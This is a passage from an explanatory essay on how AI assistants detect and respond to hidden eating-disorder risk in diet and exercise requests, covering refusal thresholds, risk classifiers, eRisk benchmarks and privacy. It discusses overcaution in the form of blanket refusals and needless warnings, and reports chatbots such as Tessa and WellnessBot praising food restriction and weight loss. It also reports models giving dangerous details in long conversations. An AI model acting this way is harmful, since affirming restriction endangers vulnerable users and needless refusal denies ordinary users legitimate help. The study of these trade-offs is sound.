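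Some participants would have improved anyway, so the comparison with people who received little or no help is more reliable. In the seven randomised trials that made this comparison, the advantage was 0.49 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.93), so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. A foundation linked to Novo Nordisk, the maker of semaglutide, paid for a fellowship that supported the research but had no role in the study.

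These trials offered structured programmes, many with psychological treatment, and the average age of participants ranged from 38 to 55. They are good evidence that weight-loss help doesn't always make vulnerable people worse, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a meal plan that a chatbot writes for a thin 19-year-old. A smaller study, *Youth with severe obesity do not demonstrate increased eating disorder symptoms*, found no overall increase in symptoms among 74 people aged 10 to 18 after family-based treatment, but it excluded anyone with a diagnosed eating disorder.

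Specialists disagree about when to recommend dieting, partly because they see different patients. *Obesity with Comorbid Eating Disorders* reports that professionals who treat obesity often recommend dieting, while those who treat eating disorders, especially anorexia and bulimia, worry about diets that pursue thinness. Tsompanaki and colleagues conclude that practitioners can offer weight-loss treatment even to people with an eating disorder, but in *Identifying Factors Which Influence Eating Disorder Risk during Behavioral Weight Management*, one participant in an expert consensus study argued that nobody with a current or past eating disorder should be offered a diet. Both views can be sensible for the patients each side has in mind, such as a heavier adult who binges and a teenager recovering from anorexia, but an assistant often can't tell which of them is asking.

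A false alarm can also be insulting. Wang and colleagues are concerned that blanket refusal treats ordinary worries as illness, and a badly placed question can do the same. Someone who asks for a lighter lasagne recipe and is asked about purging may reasonably feel accused. People with a higher body weight may already have had doctors attribute every complaint to their size, and an assistant that treats any mention of weight as suspect would add to that experience.

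Some evidence, though not about eating, suggests that users notice when an assistant becomes too cautious. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users and found in testing that the pushback could feel excessive. Intrusion is a larger concern if the service keeps a record of its flags. A flag is a guess about someone's mental health, and people who turned to a chatbot for privacy may not want a company to store it.

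Finally, a user whom an assistant turns away may go to a less careful assistant or a forum where strangers praise starvation. A participant in the consensus study described some people who seek weight loss as desperate to be thin and escape stigma, and so unusually willing to accept risky methods. Developers can't assume that a refusal prevents the diet, and they would find it hard to check because they see only that the user stopped asking. Pehlivan notes in *Understanding dieting in young people* that dieting is already common and often happens without a professional's support.

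### What a miss costs

The most immediate consequence of missing hidden harm is that the assistant reinforces the problem. This can happen without any diet advice, as in an early exchange with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot. Sharp and colleagues describe a user who wrote that they hated their appearance, that their family didn't like them and that they had no friends or achievements. Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The reply was friendly, but someone in distress could conclude that there was no point in saying more.

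A meal plan can keep doing harm after the conversation ends. A person who already eats too little may follow it every day and treat its limits as approval from an authority. The dietitian's patient who ended up eating only a handful of foods had many conversations with ChatGPT. Over that many conversations, an assistant that misses one warning sign can give dozens of answers without questioning the restriction.

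A miss can also delay treatment. Faria and colleagues note that young people may hide an eating disorder in its early stages, and conversations with an assistant may then be one of the few places where the problem is visible. In the consensus study, one participant said that screening people in weight-loss services would uncover more eating disorders without making symptoms worse, whereas ignoring the issue would make a disorder more likely. That is one expert's opinion about trained staff who can refer patients, which an assistant cannot do.

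The physical harm can be severe. Faria and colleagues cite evidence that people with anorexia are five to eight times as likely to die in the ten years after diagnosis as people in the general population. But the harm caused by a miss is only the part that a better answer would have prevented, and most people with anorexia would still have the illness if the assistant had handled one question perfectly. However, someone who has fainted twice this week may need help today, and missing that in a single answer could do great harm. The same applies to muscle breakdown after exercise or chest pain after stimulants, whatever the base rate of compulsive exercise or overwork.

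### Autonomy and protection

People who agreed on how much harm each kind of error does could still disagree about whether an assistant should interfere. The case for autonomy is that adults may take risks with their own bodies. They can run ultramarathons, fast for their faith and work through the weekend, and society often admires them for it. An assistant that withholds help because a person resembles others who became ill is judging that person by a statistic. If 27% of its flags were right, it would be wrong about nearly three in four of the people it flagged. People who do have an eating disorder also keep their right to an answer, since most of them can still make most decisions about their lives.

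John Stuart Mill gave this position its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859), but he also described one of its limits. He imagined a person about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, Mill thought the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child or in no state to think properly.

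Later philosophers called this kind of interference soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that aren't fully informed or voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides choices that are. Most of the argument about socially endorsed requests is about whether someone with an active eating disorder is choosing freely. People who favor protection can point out that the illness changes what a person wants, that starvation makes thinking more rigid, and that many patients who recover are glad somebody stepped in. People who favor autonomy can answer that almost any strong desire could be called a symptom, and that a chatbot that has read three sentences is poorly placed to make that judgment.

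Advocates of protection can also argue that declining to write a diet plan is milder than pulling someone off a bridge, because the user remains free to diet and nobody has a right to another person's help with something dangerous. This argument is good when the user can get help elsewhere, but weaker if a few companies supply the assistants that most people use and those assistants all refuse the same requests.

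On either view, a warning or a question is much easier to justify than a refusal, because it gives the user information and leaves the choice with them. Telling an adult who feels faint that the diet may be the cause is hard to object to, but refusing that adult's request for a moderate meal plan needs stronger evidence of danger. Mill himself made an exception for children, and both sides would accept more protection for them.

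### Calculating the threshold

Decision theory can turn these judgements into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a request is risky, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless request (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a risky one (a false negative). Assume for now that acting always prevents the harm.

If the assistant acts, it pays C_FP whenever the request is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it doesn't act, it pays C_FN whenever the request is risky, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is better when:

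(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the annoyance of one unnecessary sentence of caution counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongful refusal might count as 20 and a miss as 200. The threshold for adding a sentence is then 1 ÷ 201, or 0.5%, and the threshold for refusing is 20 ÷ 220, or 9.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer shouldn't use a single threshold for every response.

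Without a detector, every diet request in the example has a 2% probability of risk, above the 0.5% threshold, so the assistant should add a sentence to every answer. With the detector, the probability is 27% for a flagged request and only 0.2% for an unflagged one, so the assistant should add the sentence only when a request is flagged. Among young people starting a diet, where the base rate may be 10%, even unflagged requests would have a probability of about 1.2%, and the assistant would again add the sentence to every answer. Later messages can move a user across either threshold.

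The disagreement between autonomy and protection affects this calculation mainly through the costs assigned to each error. Someone who thinks a miss costs 2,000 units would refuse when the chance of harm is above 1%, and without a detector would refuse every diet request in the example. Someone who thinks a miss costs 50 would refuse only above 29%, so would not refuse even the flagged requests. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two costs. If a wrongful refusal costs 20 and a miss costs 200, a developer is prepared to refuse up to ten harmless users to protect one at risk.

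The assumption that acting always averts the harm is much harder to defend than any of these cost estimates. Refusal costs twenty times as much as a sentence, so it can only make sense if it averts more harm, and the assumption rules that out.

If an action averts only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes:

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + *e* × C_FN)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an added sentence averts 5% of the harm and a refusal averts half. The threshold for adding the sentence rises from 0.5% to 9.1%, and the threshold for refusing rises from 9.1% to 17%. The table shows the total cost of five policies for the million requests in the example.

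| Policy | Cost if acting always averts the harm | Cost if a sentence averts 5% and a refusal 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone normally | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Add a sentence to flagged requests | 449,000 | 3,869,000 |
| Add a sentence to every request | 980,000 | 4,780,000 |
| Refuse flagged requests | 1,380,000 | 3,180,000 |
| Refuse every request | 19,600,000 | 21,600,000 |

In the middle column, adding a sentence to flagged requests is the best policy by a wide margin. In the last column it is barely better than doing nothing, and refusing flagged requests does better. But that result is sensitive to how much harm a refusal averts. If it averted only a quarter of the harm, the total for refusing flagged requests would be 4,080,000, slightly worse than answering everyone normally. Even a quarter may be optimistic, since a person who wants to restrict food can ask elsewhere. If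 refusal makes some ill people feel ashamed and less likely to seek help, *e* could be negative, and then no probability would justify refusing.

Refusing every request is the worst policy in both columns, and remains so unless a miss is far worse than assumed here. The choice among the other policies depends heavily on how much harm each response prevents, so developers would learn more by studying what users do after a warning or a refusal than by refining the estimates of how bad each error is.

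The formula also applies to training and work, but the inputs are less certain. Estimates of the prevalence of exercise addiction vary several-fold, overwork is not a diagnosis, and there is no comparable figure for how often people who ask about training or work are at risk.

### When every answer carries a caution

The 0.5% threshold for an added sentence can lead to a caution on every diet answer, such as a line about talking to a dietitian, and users would probably soon stop reading it. Hospitals have had this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about so many possible drug interactions that they override most of the alerts, including some that matter.

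The formula misses this because it treats each answer separately. The effect of a warning depends on how many the user has already seen. They may stop to think about the first but will hardly notice the fortieth. So *e* falls and the annoyance grows as the assistant adds more warnings. If people with an eating disorder ask about food more often than others, they will see the warning most often and may be the quickest to start ignoring it. Some may also learn which words trigger it and avoid them, which would remove the signs that a detector needs.

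A warning can be worthwhile even if it usually fails, but a generic sentence that everyone sees seems very unlikely to work often enough. If adding it to an answer has a downside of 1 unit and the base rate is 2%, it has to avert about a quarter of the harm to break even. A remark that responds to something the user said, such as having felt faint, has a better chance because it is rare and clearly meant for them.

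Another way to avoid the problem is to use a safeguard that most users never notice. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which give ChatGPT context about earlier signs of risk, and found that answers in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without them, and that users had no meaningful preference between the two. If the same were true for conversations about eating, a false alarm could burden users much less than even one extra sentence would. So far, though, OpenAI has used the summaries only for self-harm and harm to others, where the signs are usually more explicit than in a request for a stricter diet.

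## How an assistant can detect risk across a conversation

Some signs of risk mean little on their own. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a fasting schedule, then says over the next few messages that they want no exceptions, are fasting to make up for last night's dinner, and feel faint but want to carry on. Many users who are not at risk might make one of these remarks, but far fewer would make all three.

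### How the evidence adds up

An assistant could apply Bayes' rule after each message, multiplying the odds of risk by the new sign's likelihood ratio. The table starts from a base rate of 2%, and its likelihood ratios are illustrative.

| What the user reveals | Likelihood ratio | Odds of risk | Probability of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a fasting schedule | None yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Wants no exceptions | 3 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
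| Is fasting to make up for a meal | 4 | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| Feels faint but wants to carry on | 6 | 72 to 49 | 60% |

Even the strongest of these signs would have raised the probability to only 11% on its own.

Reassuring remarks should lower the estimate. If the user then mentions enjoying a long family lunch on Sunday, and people at risk say such things a third as often as others, the odds fall to 24 to 49, a probability of about 33%. A detector that counts only warning signs will tend to flag talkative users, because the count rises the longer a person talks.

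### Why the estimate is too confident

The 60% is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent. This means assuming, for example, that harmless users who want no exceptions are no more likely than other harmless users to fast after a big meal. But a strict fasting programme might teach its followers to do both, and to ignore light-headedness as well. Someone without an eating disorder could then show all three signs just by following the programme, although their light-headedness would still need attention.

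Suppose that among people who have already shown the first two signs, the third appears in 75% of risky cases and 50% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.5 instead of 6, and the final probability is 27%. An assistant set to refuse above 50% would refuse under the first calculation but not under the second.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) reports a similar problem with a system that looks for depression in Reddit posts. Nine people in the comparison group set off a false alarm in every version of the system, each with an estimated probability above 97%. They wrote with empathy about depression, describing other people's experiences or their own past episodes. The classifier could not distinguish this style from that of someone currently depressed, and more posts in the same style added very little new evidence. Chiu also tried waiting for three confident readings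 in a row before raising an alert. In a test on 179 people, this reduced false alarms only from 17 to 16, as one would expect if most of them came from a lasting writing habit rather than a passing mood.

A better approach is to estimate risk from whole conversations and check the estimates against outcomes. About 60% of the conversations a detector scores at 60% should turn out to be risky. To check this, a developer needs conversations from people whose health is known, and these are hard to collect.

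### Seven ways to detect risk

An assistant can draw on several detectors at once, and they differ in how much of the fasting conversation they can use.

| Detector | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one message | The latest message | A risk score or label |
| Classifier on the whole conversation | Every message so far | A score that can change after each message |
| The model's own reasoning | The conversation, the system prompt and any stored notes | A judgement, often visible only through the answer |
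| System-prompt instructions | None of their own, since they tell the model what to look for | A change in how the model reads and answers |
| Memory across conversations | Notes on earlier chats | Background for the next answer |
| Age signals | Account details and patterns of use | An estimated age group |
| A clarifying question | Whatever the user chooses to reply | New evidence |

**A single-message classifier** is fast, uses little compute, and works best when one message is enough to reveal the problem. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) contrasts two posts. One writer wishes they could eat without guilt, as they used to, which could well indicate an eating disorder. The other says only that the week was hard, which is too vague to link to depression. In the fasting conversation, this classifier would score each remark separately and never calculate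 the combined figure.

**A classifier on the whole conversation** can combine the remarks. Anthropic uses one to scan active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide or self-harm, including in fiction, and to trigger its helpline banner. Such a classifier can miss a brief sign in a long history. Chiu's system averages all of a person's posts, so one revealing post counts for less as others accumulate. Every version missed the same three depressed people, and its estimate for them never rose above 30% in hundreds of rounds.

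Chiu tried to fix this by keeping only the posts that resembled symptoms on a depression questionnaire, but the system's error score roughly doubled. The filter made empathetic writers look more depressed and removed the unremarkable posts that revealed some depressed people's risk. A filter that kept only messages resembling symptoms of an eating disorder might likewise remove a cheerful request for more discipline.

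**The model's own reasoning** is the most flexible detector. A capable model can infer that a question about salt tablets is more worrying after a remark about fainting, even if nobody trained it on that combination. But its judgement can vary when the same prompt is repeated, and may get worse as a conversation goes on. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. OpenAI also planned to detect users who say they feel invincible after going without sleep, one of the few measures relevant to overwork. More recently, a co-founder of Mpathic, which tests how models handle subtle signs of eating disorders, told Axios that the quality of advice still tends to fall in extended conversations. Mpathic sells its services to AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

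**System-prompt instructions** can greatly affect how a model uses what it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout 63% of them without a system prompt and 90% with the Claude.ai one. The margins of error were 10 and 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The result doesn't show whether the instructions helped the model notice more or act better on what it noticed. The instructions also work only in products that include them, so a company building a fitness app on the same model has to write its own.

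**Memory across conversations** can reveal a pattern that no single chat contains, such as a goal weight that keeps falling. OpenAI uses memory this way in its safety summaries, which cover self-harm and harm to others and are written by a separate model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a developer extended the method to eating, a mistaken note that a user was starving themselves could distort later answers about food.

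**Age signals** can change the starting probability, though they carry no direct information about how someone eats. If the person asking about fasting belonged to a group with a 10% base rate, like the young Australians starting a diet, the same three signs would raise the probability to 25%, 57% and 89%, instead of 6%, 20% and 60%. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT takes extra care with several kinds of content, including content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

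These protections don't depend on any sign of illness, so they can help a teenager who shows none. They don't help a 45-year-old with anorexia, and OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude.ai. When it described these safeguards, its classifiers flagged users who said they were under 18, and it was developing another to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

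**A clarifying question** is the only one of these detectors that can produce evidence the user hasn't already given. Suppose the assistant had stopped when it put the probability that the user was at risk at 20%, and asked what happens when the user has to break a fast early. If 60% of people at risk and 10% of others would give a worrying answer, such an answer raises the probability to 60%, and a relaxed one lowers it to 10%.

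That calculation assumes people answer openly. If only 30% of those at risk would give a worrying answer, a relaxed answer lowers the probability only to 16%. People who hide their symptoms, or who see their restriction as a healthy choice, may sound relaxed, so an assistant shouldn't treat one calm reply as proof that the person is safe.

### Early detection in forum posts

Researchers have studied detecting risk over time mainly in social media posts. The best-known series of tests is eRisk, in which teams run their systems on the same data. It began with depression in 2017 and added anorexia in 2018. The most recent anorexia task was in 2024, so its results are not a good measure of what current models can do.

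In the 2018 eRisk task, the organisers released each person's Reddit history in ten chunks (*t-SS3*, 2019). By 2024 they were releasing one post or comment at a time. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2024* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test contained 92 people with anorexia and 692 without. After each post, a system could wait or raise an alert, and it couldn't take an alert back.

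The organisers wanted systems to be both accurate and quick, so they used a measure called early risk detection error, or ERDE. Each person in the test adds a cost:

- missing someone at risk costs 1
- a false alarm costs a smaller amount, about 0.13 in the first depression task
- a correct alert after *k* posts costs 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k* − *o*)), where *o* is a deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts
- correctly raising no alert costs nothing

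ERDE is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. With a deadline of 50 posts, the penalty for a correct alert is almost 0 after 40 posts, 0.5 after 50 and nearly 1 after 60, which is almost as bad as no alert at all.

*A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) explains that the penalty for a false alarm was the share of people in the test who had depression, 52 out of 401, or about 0.13. The penalty for a missed case was 1. Ignoring delay, these penalties imply that a system should raise an alert whenever the probability of risk exceeds about 11%. How cautious a winning system should be therefore depended on the make-up of the dataset, not on a judgement about how much a false alarm harms anyone.

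The table shows four entries from the 2024 anorexia task, scored with a deadline of 50 posts.

| Entry | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of anorexia cases found | Median posts before a correct alert | ERDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP-UNED, run 1 | 67% | 97% | 14 | 0.04 |
| Riewe-Perla, run 0 | 45% | 97% | 6 | 0.02 |
| GVIS, run 1 | 12% | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |
| COS-470-Team-2, run 0 | 0% | 0% | None | 0.12 |

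The Riewe-Perla entry had the best ERDE score, although more than half of its alerts were wrong. The GVIS entry raised an alert for almost everyone and the COS-470 entry found nobody, yet their scores of 0.10 and 0.12 don't look disastrous on a scale where a miss scores 1. Parapar and colleagues list among ERDE's flaws that it is hard to interpret and that its penalty is abrupt. They also report a latency-weighted F1 score, which multiplies a standard measure of accuracy by a speed factor that falls gradually with delay. NLP-UNED came first on that measure, with 0.75 out of 1.

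Thompson and Errecalde (2024), in *A Time-Aware Approach to Early Detection of Anorexia*, trained a system to minimise ERDE directly. Their team's three entries found 96% to 99% of the anorexia cases, but only 35% to 42% of their alerts were correct. That trade-off might suit a service in which a trained person reviews each alert, but would be less suitable for an assistant if every alert changed the answer a user received.

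Even NLP-UNED's alerts would be wrong more often in ordinary use, where a smaller share of people would be at risk. Its figures imply that it falsely flagged about 6% of the people without anorexia, who made up 88% of the test group. If it were equally accurate in a group where 2% of people were at risk, only about a quarter of its alerts would be right.

In a separate 2024 task, systems used only people's posts to estimate their answers to 22 questions from the EDE-Q, the longer eating disorder questionnaire. The test included just 18 people. At least one entry did slightly worse than a baseline that gave everyone the highest answer to every question. That baseline was right 45% of the time, which suggests many of the 18 had severe symptoms. If so, the task was a poor guide to how well a system would recognise milder problems.

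### Why chat is different

In the 2024 eRisk training data on anorexia, the organisers marked the users who had explicitly mentioned a diagnosis. A system trained on these labels may become good at finding people who know they are ill and are willing to write about it. Someone who sees restricting food as self-improvement might have ended up in the comparison group.

The time scale is different too. People with anorexia in the 2024 test had each written an average of 305 posts and comments over about 16 months, so an alert after 14 posts is early. But a person who asks an assistant for a meal plan may get one after a single message.

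People also write differently to an assistant. On a forum they tell other people about their lives, whereas a typical message to an assistant is an instruction, such as "make this stricter." Many people in the forum comparison group presumably wrote about subjects other than food, which would make them easier to distinguish from people with anorexia. A diet assistant has to distinguish among users who are all asking about food. Its answers also affect what users write next, which doesn't happen when a system reads old posts.

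The newer eRisk tasks are closer to conversation, but they have moved away from eating disorders. The 2025 detection task gave systems whole Reddit threads, including other people's replies, to check for signs of depression. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry found 94% of the depressed users, and that 77% of its alerts were correct. Its median correct alert came after eight threads. Chiu's 2026 results suggest that other people's words can help a system interpret a user's own. Including them raised the share of alerts that were correct from 71% to 80%, while the share of cases found stayed about the same, at 65%.

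The 2025 edition also included a trial in which systems interviewed 12 characters played by ChatGPT. Three clinicians had judged how depressed each character was. The systems chose the questions and decided when to stop. Average interview length ranged from about 7 to 31 messages across teams. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) presents a later system that uses several language models to screen for depression through conversation.

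This is the closest research to an assistant asking a clarifying question, but the characters were unusually cooperative. Their instructions barred self-diagnosis and included goals such as answering candidly. A real user who fears losing a diet plan has a reason to be less candid. A similar trial for eating disorders would need characters who defend their food restriction and sometimes mislead the interviewer.

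### Noticing a risk and acting on it

A model can recognise danger and still give a harmful answer. Anthropic tested this in Claude Sonnet 5 with conversations in which a user mentioned something distressing early on, such as losing a job. Later messages did not mention it again, but they could draw out information relevant to suicide. The model recognised the risky context about as often as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but acted on it less consistently later in the conversation and gave potentially dangerous details more often. The Claude.ai system prompt reduced the problem.

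Anthropic doesn't publish separate rates for noticing and acting, so the size of the gap is unknown. The finding also concerns suicide and self-harm, where the danger is usually more obvious than in a request for a stricter diet. In the closest observation about eating, Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to volunteer figures such as a user's body mass index, or to suggest changes in behaviour, after the user had disclosed disordered eating. Because the model already had that information and generally sounded supportive, better detection alone would probably not have fixed the answer.

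The distinction between detecting risk and acting on it affects where a developer should focus. If a model detects 90 of 100 risky conversations and acts on 60% of those, it protects 54 users. Detecting all 100 would raise that number only to 60, while acting on 90% of the conversations it already detects would raise it to 81.

The gap may exist because the latest message usually contains a specific request that the model can easily answer, while the reason for caution lies many messages back. A short note recording the concern, which the model reads before every answer, could remedy this. OpenAI says that its work on connecting earlier signs with later requests improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. It didn't publish the starting rate, and it changed both the model's training and its policies, so we can't tell from this result how much a note alone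 would help.

Tests can grade a model's abilities separately. Mpathic's clinicians, for example, assess how well a model detects a problem, how it interprets the problem and how good its response is. A single grade for the final answer would not show which step failed.

### The privacy objection

An assistant that assesses the mental health of someone who asked only for a fasting schedule creates sensitive information that the person never chose to give. An employer, an insurer or a parent could misuse it if it leaked. The assessment may also be wrong, as most flags on diet requests probably would be.

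Part of this objection has a basis in European data protection law, which gives health data extra protection. The EU's highest court has held that even an online order for medicine can count as health data, so it would be hard to argue that a stored label such as "possible eating disorder" does not.

Supporters of detection can reply that an assistant can't give good advice without making some inferences about health. If a user says they feel faint, the assistant has to consider why before it can answer sensibly. Ignoring the remark wouldn't protect the user's privacy, because they have already shared it. This is a convincing reason to use a sign within the conversation where it appeared, but not to keep a record of it afterwards.

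An assistant can also respond to a sign without naming an illness. It can repeat what the user said ("you mentioned feeling faint") without adding a diagnosis ("you may have anorexia"). However, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 had become more likely to introduce a diagnostic label, usually depression, that the user hadn't disclosed, and that the system prompt was less effective at stopping this than it had been for an earlier model.

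Memory across conversations requires storage, which is harder to defend. OpenAI says its safety summaries are narrow in scope, kept for a limited time, and used only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Its announcement doesn't specify the time limit. These limits suit a threat to life better than a suspicion that someone diets too much, which could apply to millions of people and last for years.

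Developers could let users see and correct what the system has inferred about them, as OpenAI does with age. Users can check their age category in their settings, and an adult misclassified as a teenager can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. Persona, the outside company that handles the check, deletes these within seven days. But no document can prove that someone doesn't have an eating disorder. Letting users delete the inference would help people who were wrongly flagged, but a person hiding an illness could delete it too.

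## How an assistant can respond when it is unsure

An assistant usually has to answer before it can know whether the user is at risk. Besides writing the plan as asked or refusing, it can change the plan, mention a danger, ask a question, leave out numbers or suggest someone who can help.

Suppose a woman writes, "Make me a ten-week running plan for my half marathon. No rest days. I want to stay disciplined." The table lists possible responses from least to most intrusive. Her request is the same in every row, and the middle column shows what else she has told the assistant. The replies are illustrative.

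| Response | What else she has said | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | She has run every day for years without injury | "Here's your plan. I've kept several of the daily runs short and slow so you can recover from the hard ones." |
| Give an answer that is safe whether or not she is at risk | Nothing | "Here's a plan with two rest days a week. I know you asked for none, but your body adapts to training while it recovers." |
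| Add one relevant risk | She has only just started running | The same plan, plus: "Your bones will adapt more slowly than your lungs. If one spot hurts more each time you run, stop and see a doctor." |
| Ask a question | She was furious with herself for missing a run last week | "I can help with that. What usually happens on days when you can't run?" |
| Withhold numbers and targets | She doesn't let herself eat dinner unless she has run | "Having to earn dinner sounds exhausting. I'd like to leave distances and schedules aside for now. What would make it easier to eat on a day off?" |
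| Suggest a person or service | Her periods stopped months ago | "Periods can stop when a runner eats too little for her training, though there are other causes. Please see a doctor before you train harder. I can help you work out what to say." |
| Decline | She has a stress fracture and wants to run on it | "I won't plan runs on a fracture, because that could make it much worse. I can help you ask your doctor which exercise is safe for now." |

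More intrusive responses generally need stronger evidence, because they cost a healthy user more if the assistant is wrong.

### When each response fits and how it fails

A normal answer is right for most requests about food and exercise, but it can do harm even when it is accurate. The clinician who reviewed answers for Pucci and colleagues was concerned about questions such as "Can I eat butter?", because people with eating disorders may ask them repeatedly for reassurance. Answering "yes" is accurate, but the person may come to depend on someone else's permission to eat. The same could happen with a runner who asks every evening whether she may take tomorrow off, though this is a guess by analogy.

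When the assistant knows nothing else about the user, a good default is an answer that helps an ordinary user and does little harm to one at risk. Adding rest days to a running plan is a good example, since healthy runners benefit from them too. The assistant should tell the runner that it has added them, so that it doesn't override her request without her knowledge.

This approach fails when two users need opposite advice, as a person with diabetes and a person with anorexia might about eating a doughnut. Recognising what is safe can also take specialist knowledge. Brittany Matheson, one of the experts Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, had to caution the developers of a digital tool that relaxation exercises directing attention to the stomach, thighs or legs could trigger a patient's preoccupation with those parts of the body.

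Mentioning a single risk works best when it is specific and the user may not know about it. It is less useful if the user already knows the risk and sees taking it as proof of commitment. A list of four or five risks will probably look like boilerplate, and the user may skip all of them.

A question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the assistant does next. Clinicians also use questions to move a patient away from arguing about numbers. Savannah Erwin, another of Winecoff and Klyman's experts, suggested asking a patient who questions their calorie needs, "What does it mean to give yourself nourishment?" This question could work well in therapy but would probably puzzle someone who only wanted to know how calorie needs are calculated.

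The specialists whom Pucci and colleagues consulted suggested brief pauses to interrupt an impulsive request, for example by asking, "Are you sure you want to know this?" A healthy user could find that question patronising, and a determined user could say yes. Asking the runner what happens on days when she can't run is less loaded and would reveal more. The assistant then has to interpret her answer. The specialists contrasted someone who stayed at home because they were sad with someone who stayed at home to punish themselves for eating. These suggestions come from clinical experience, not trials of chatbots.

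Withholding numbers makes sense once there are signs of disordered eating, since the person may treat any figure as a rule. Without deliberate effort, a model is likely to follow the user's lead. Pucci and colleagues found that when a request mentioned a calorie figure, the answers contained more numbers and more restrictive language. That is partly unavoidable, because a plan with a calorie limit has to count calories. But leaving numbers out can be dangerous, because some people with diabetes need carbohydrate figures to work out their insulin dose, whether or not they have an eating disorder. Others may need help following amounts that their dietitian has set.

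Referring a user to a person or service is most useful when they can do something the assistant can't, such as examine a painful leg. Referrals often fail because they are generic. Pucci and colleagues' specialists warned that pointing people to an official factsheet may not be enough, especially for isolated users who are looking for validation. Offering to help the runner work out what to tell her doctor gives her an easier first step.

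Declining is appropriate when the help would harm almost anyone who asked for it. Examples include a plan for running on a fracture and advice on hiding symptoms from a doctor. Even then, the assistant can usually offer other help.

### Warnings attached to a plan, and bare refusals

Suppose the assistant told the runner with the stress fracture to see a doctor and then wrote out ten weeks of daily runs. Following the advice would mean giving up something she wants, and the plan would make it easier for her to keep running and injure herself further. She could also reasonably assume that the assistant wouldn't have written the plan if the danger were serious.

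Wang and colleagues grade an answer by its likely effect on a vulnerable user rather than by its tone, and a disclaimer does not make up for harmful advice. By that standard, mentioning a risk is enough only if the rest of the answer would be acceptable without it. The new runner's plan already contains rest days, so the remark about pain improves an answer that was reasonably safe.

A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains no harmful advice, and the clinician in Pucci and colleagues' study rated every full refusal safe. But it doesn't tell the runner why she shouldn't go out tomorrow, and she may still go. Wang and colleagues' safety score gives points to an answer that avoids the harm while still engaging with the request, but not to a flat refusal.

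Research on social media gives another reason for care. Winecoff and Klyman describe users who posted about eating disorders for support or self-reflection and had their posts removed. These users felt less autonomy and a weaker sense of community, and some felt erased, which can make recovery harder. Losing a post that others could see is different from being refused in a private chat, but a person who has finally described a problem might take either as a sign that they shouldn't have mentioned it.

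Specialists disagree about whether an assistant should keep talking. Richard Lopez, a psychologist Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, worried that an assistant could mirror a young person's stream of self-criticism and make it worse. He thought the tool "should just stop working at that point." Pucci and colleagues' specialists saw more value in a reflective conversation. The disagreement may largely depend on what the assistant would say next. Stopping is better than echoing someone's self-hatred, but it is probably better still to reply without echoing it and encourage them to contact a friend.

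### A chatbot for people in recovery

In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 26 women with eating disorders a chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days and observed how they reacted to its replies. The women belonged to online support communities. Half had a formal diagnosis, and the rest identified themselves as having an eating disorder.

WellnessBot's replies came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as a supportive mentor. Each woman first wrote a plan with her recovery goals, warning signs and ways of coping. The researchers reviewed these plans and asked for changes where necessary, and one woman, for example, removed a goal of losing weight. WellnessBot therefore had the information that a general assistant has to infer.

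The chatbot still made serious mistakes. When one woman said she had lost weight after cutting back on bread and snacks, it called this "really amazing" and encouraged her to keep adjusting her diet. It told a woman with anorexia that she had done a great job of holding back when she wanted more snacks. It also described extreme hunger, which some people experience after severe restriction, as a treatment strategy.

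The researchers had warned the women that the chatbot might give harmful advice and encouraged them to evaluate its answers critically. None of them questioned its credibility during the conversations or in the interviews afterwards. Many trusted it because they knew AI learns from large amounts of data and assumed the data were reliable. The warning was about the chatbot in general, not a particular diet plan, but the women's response still gives little reason to expect that a disclaimer would make someone reject a plan they wanted.

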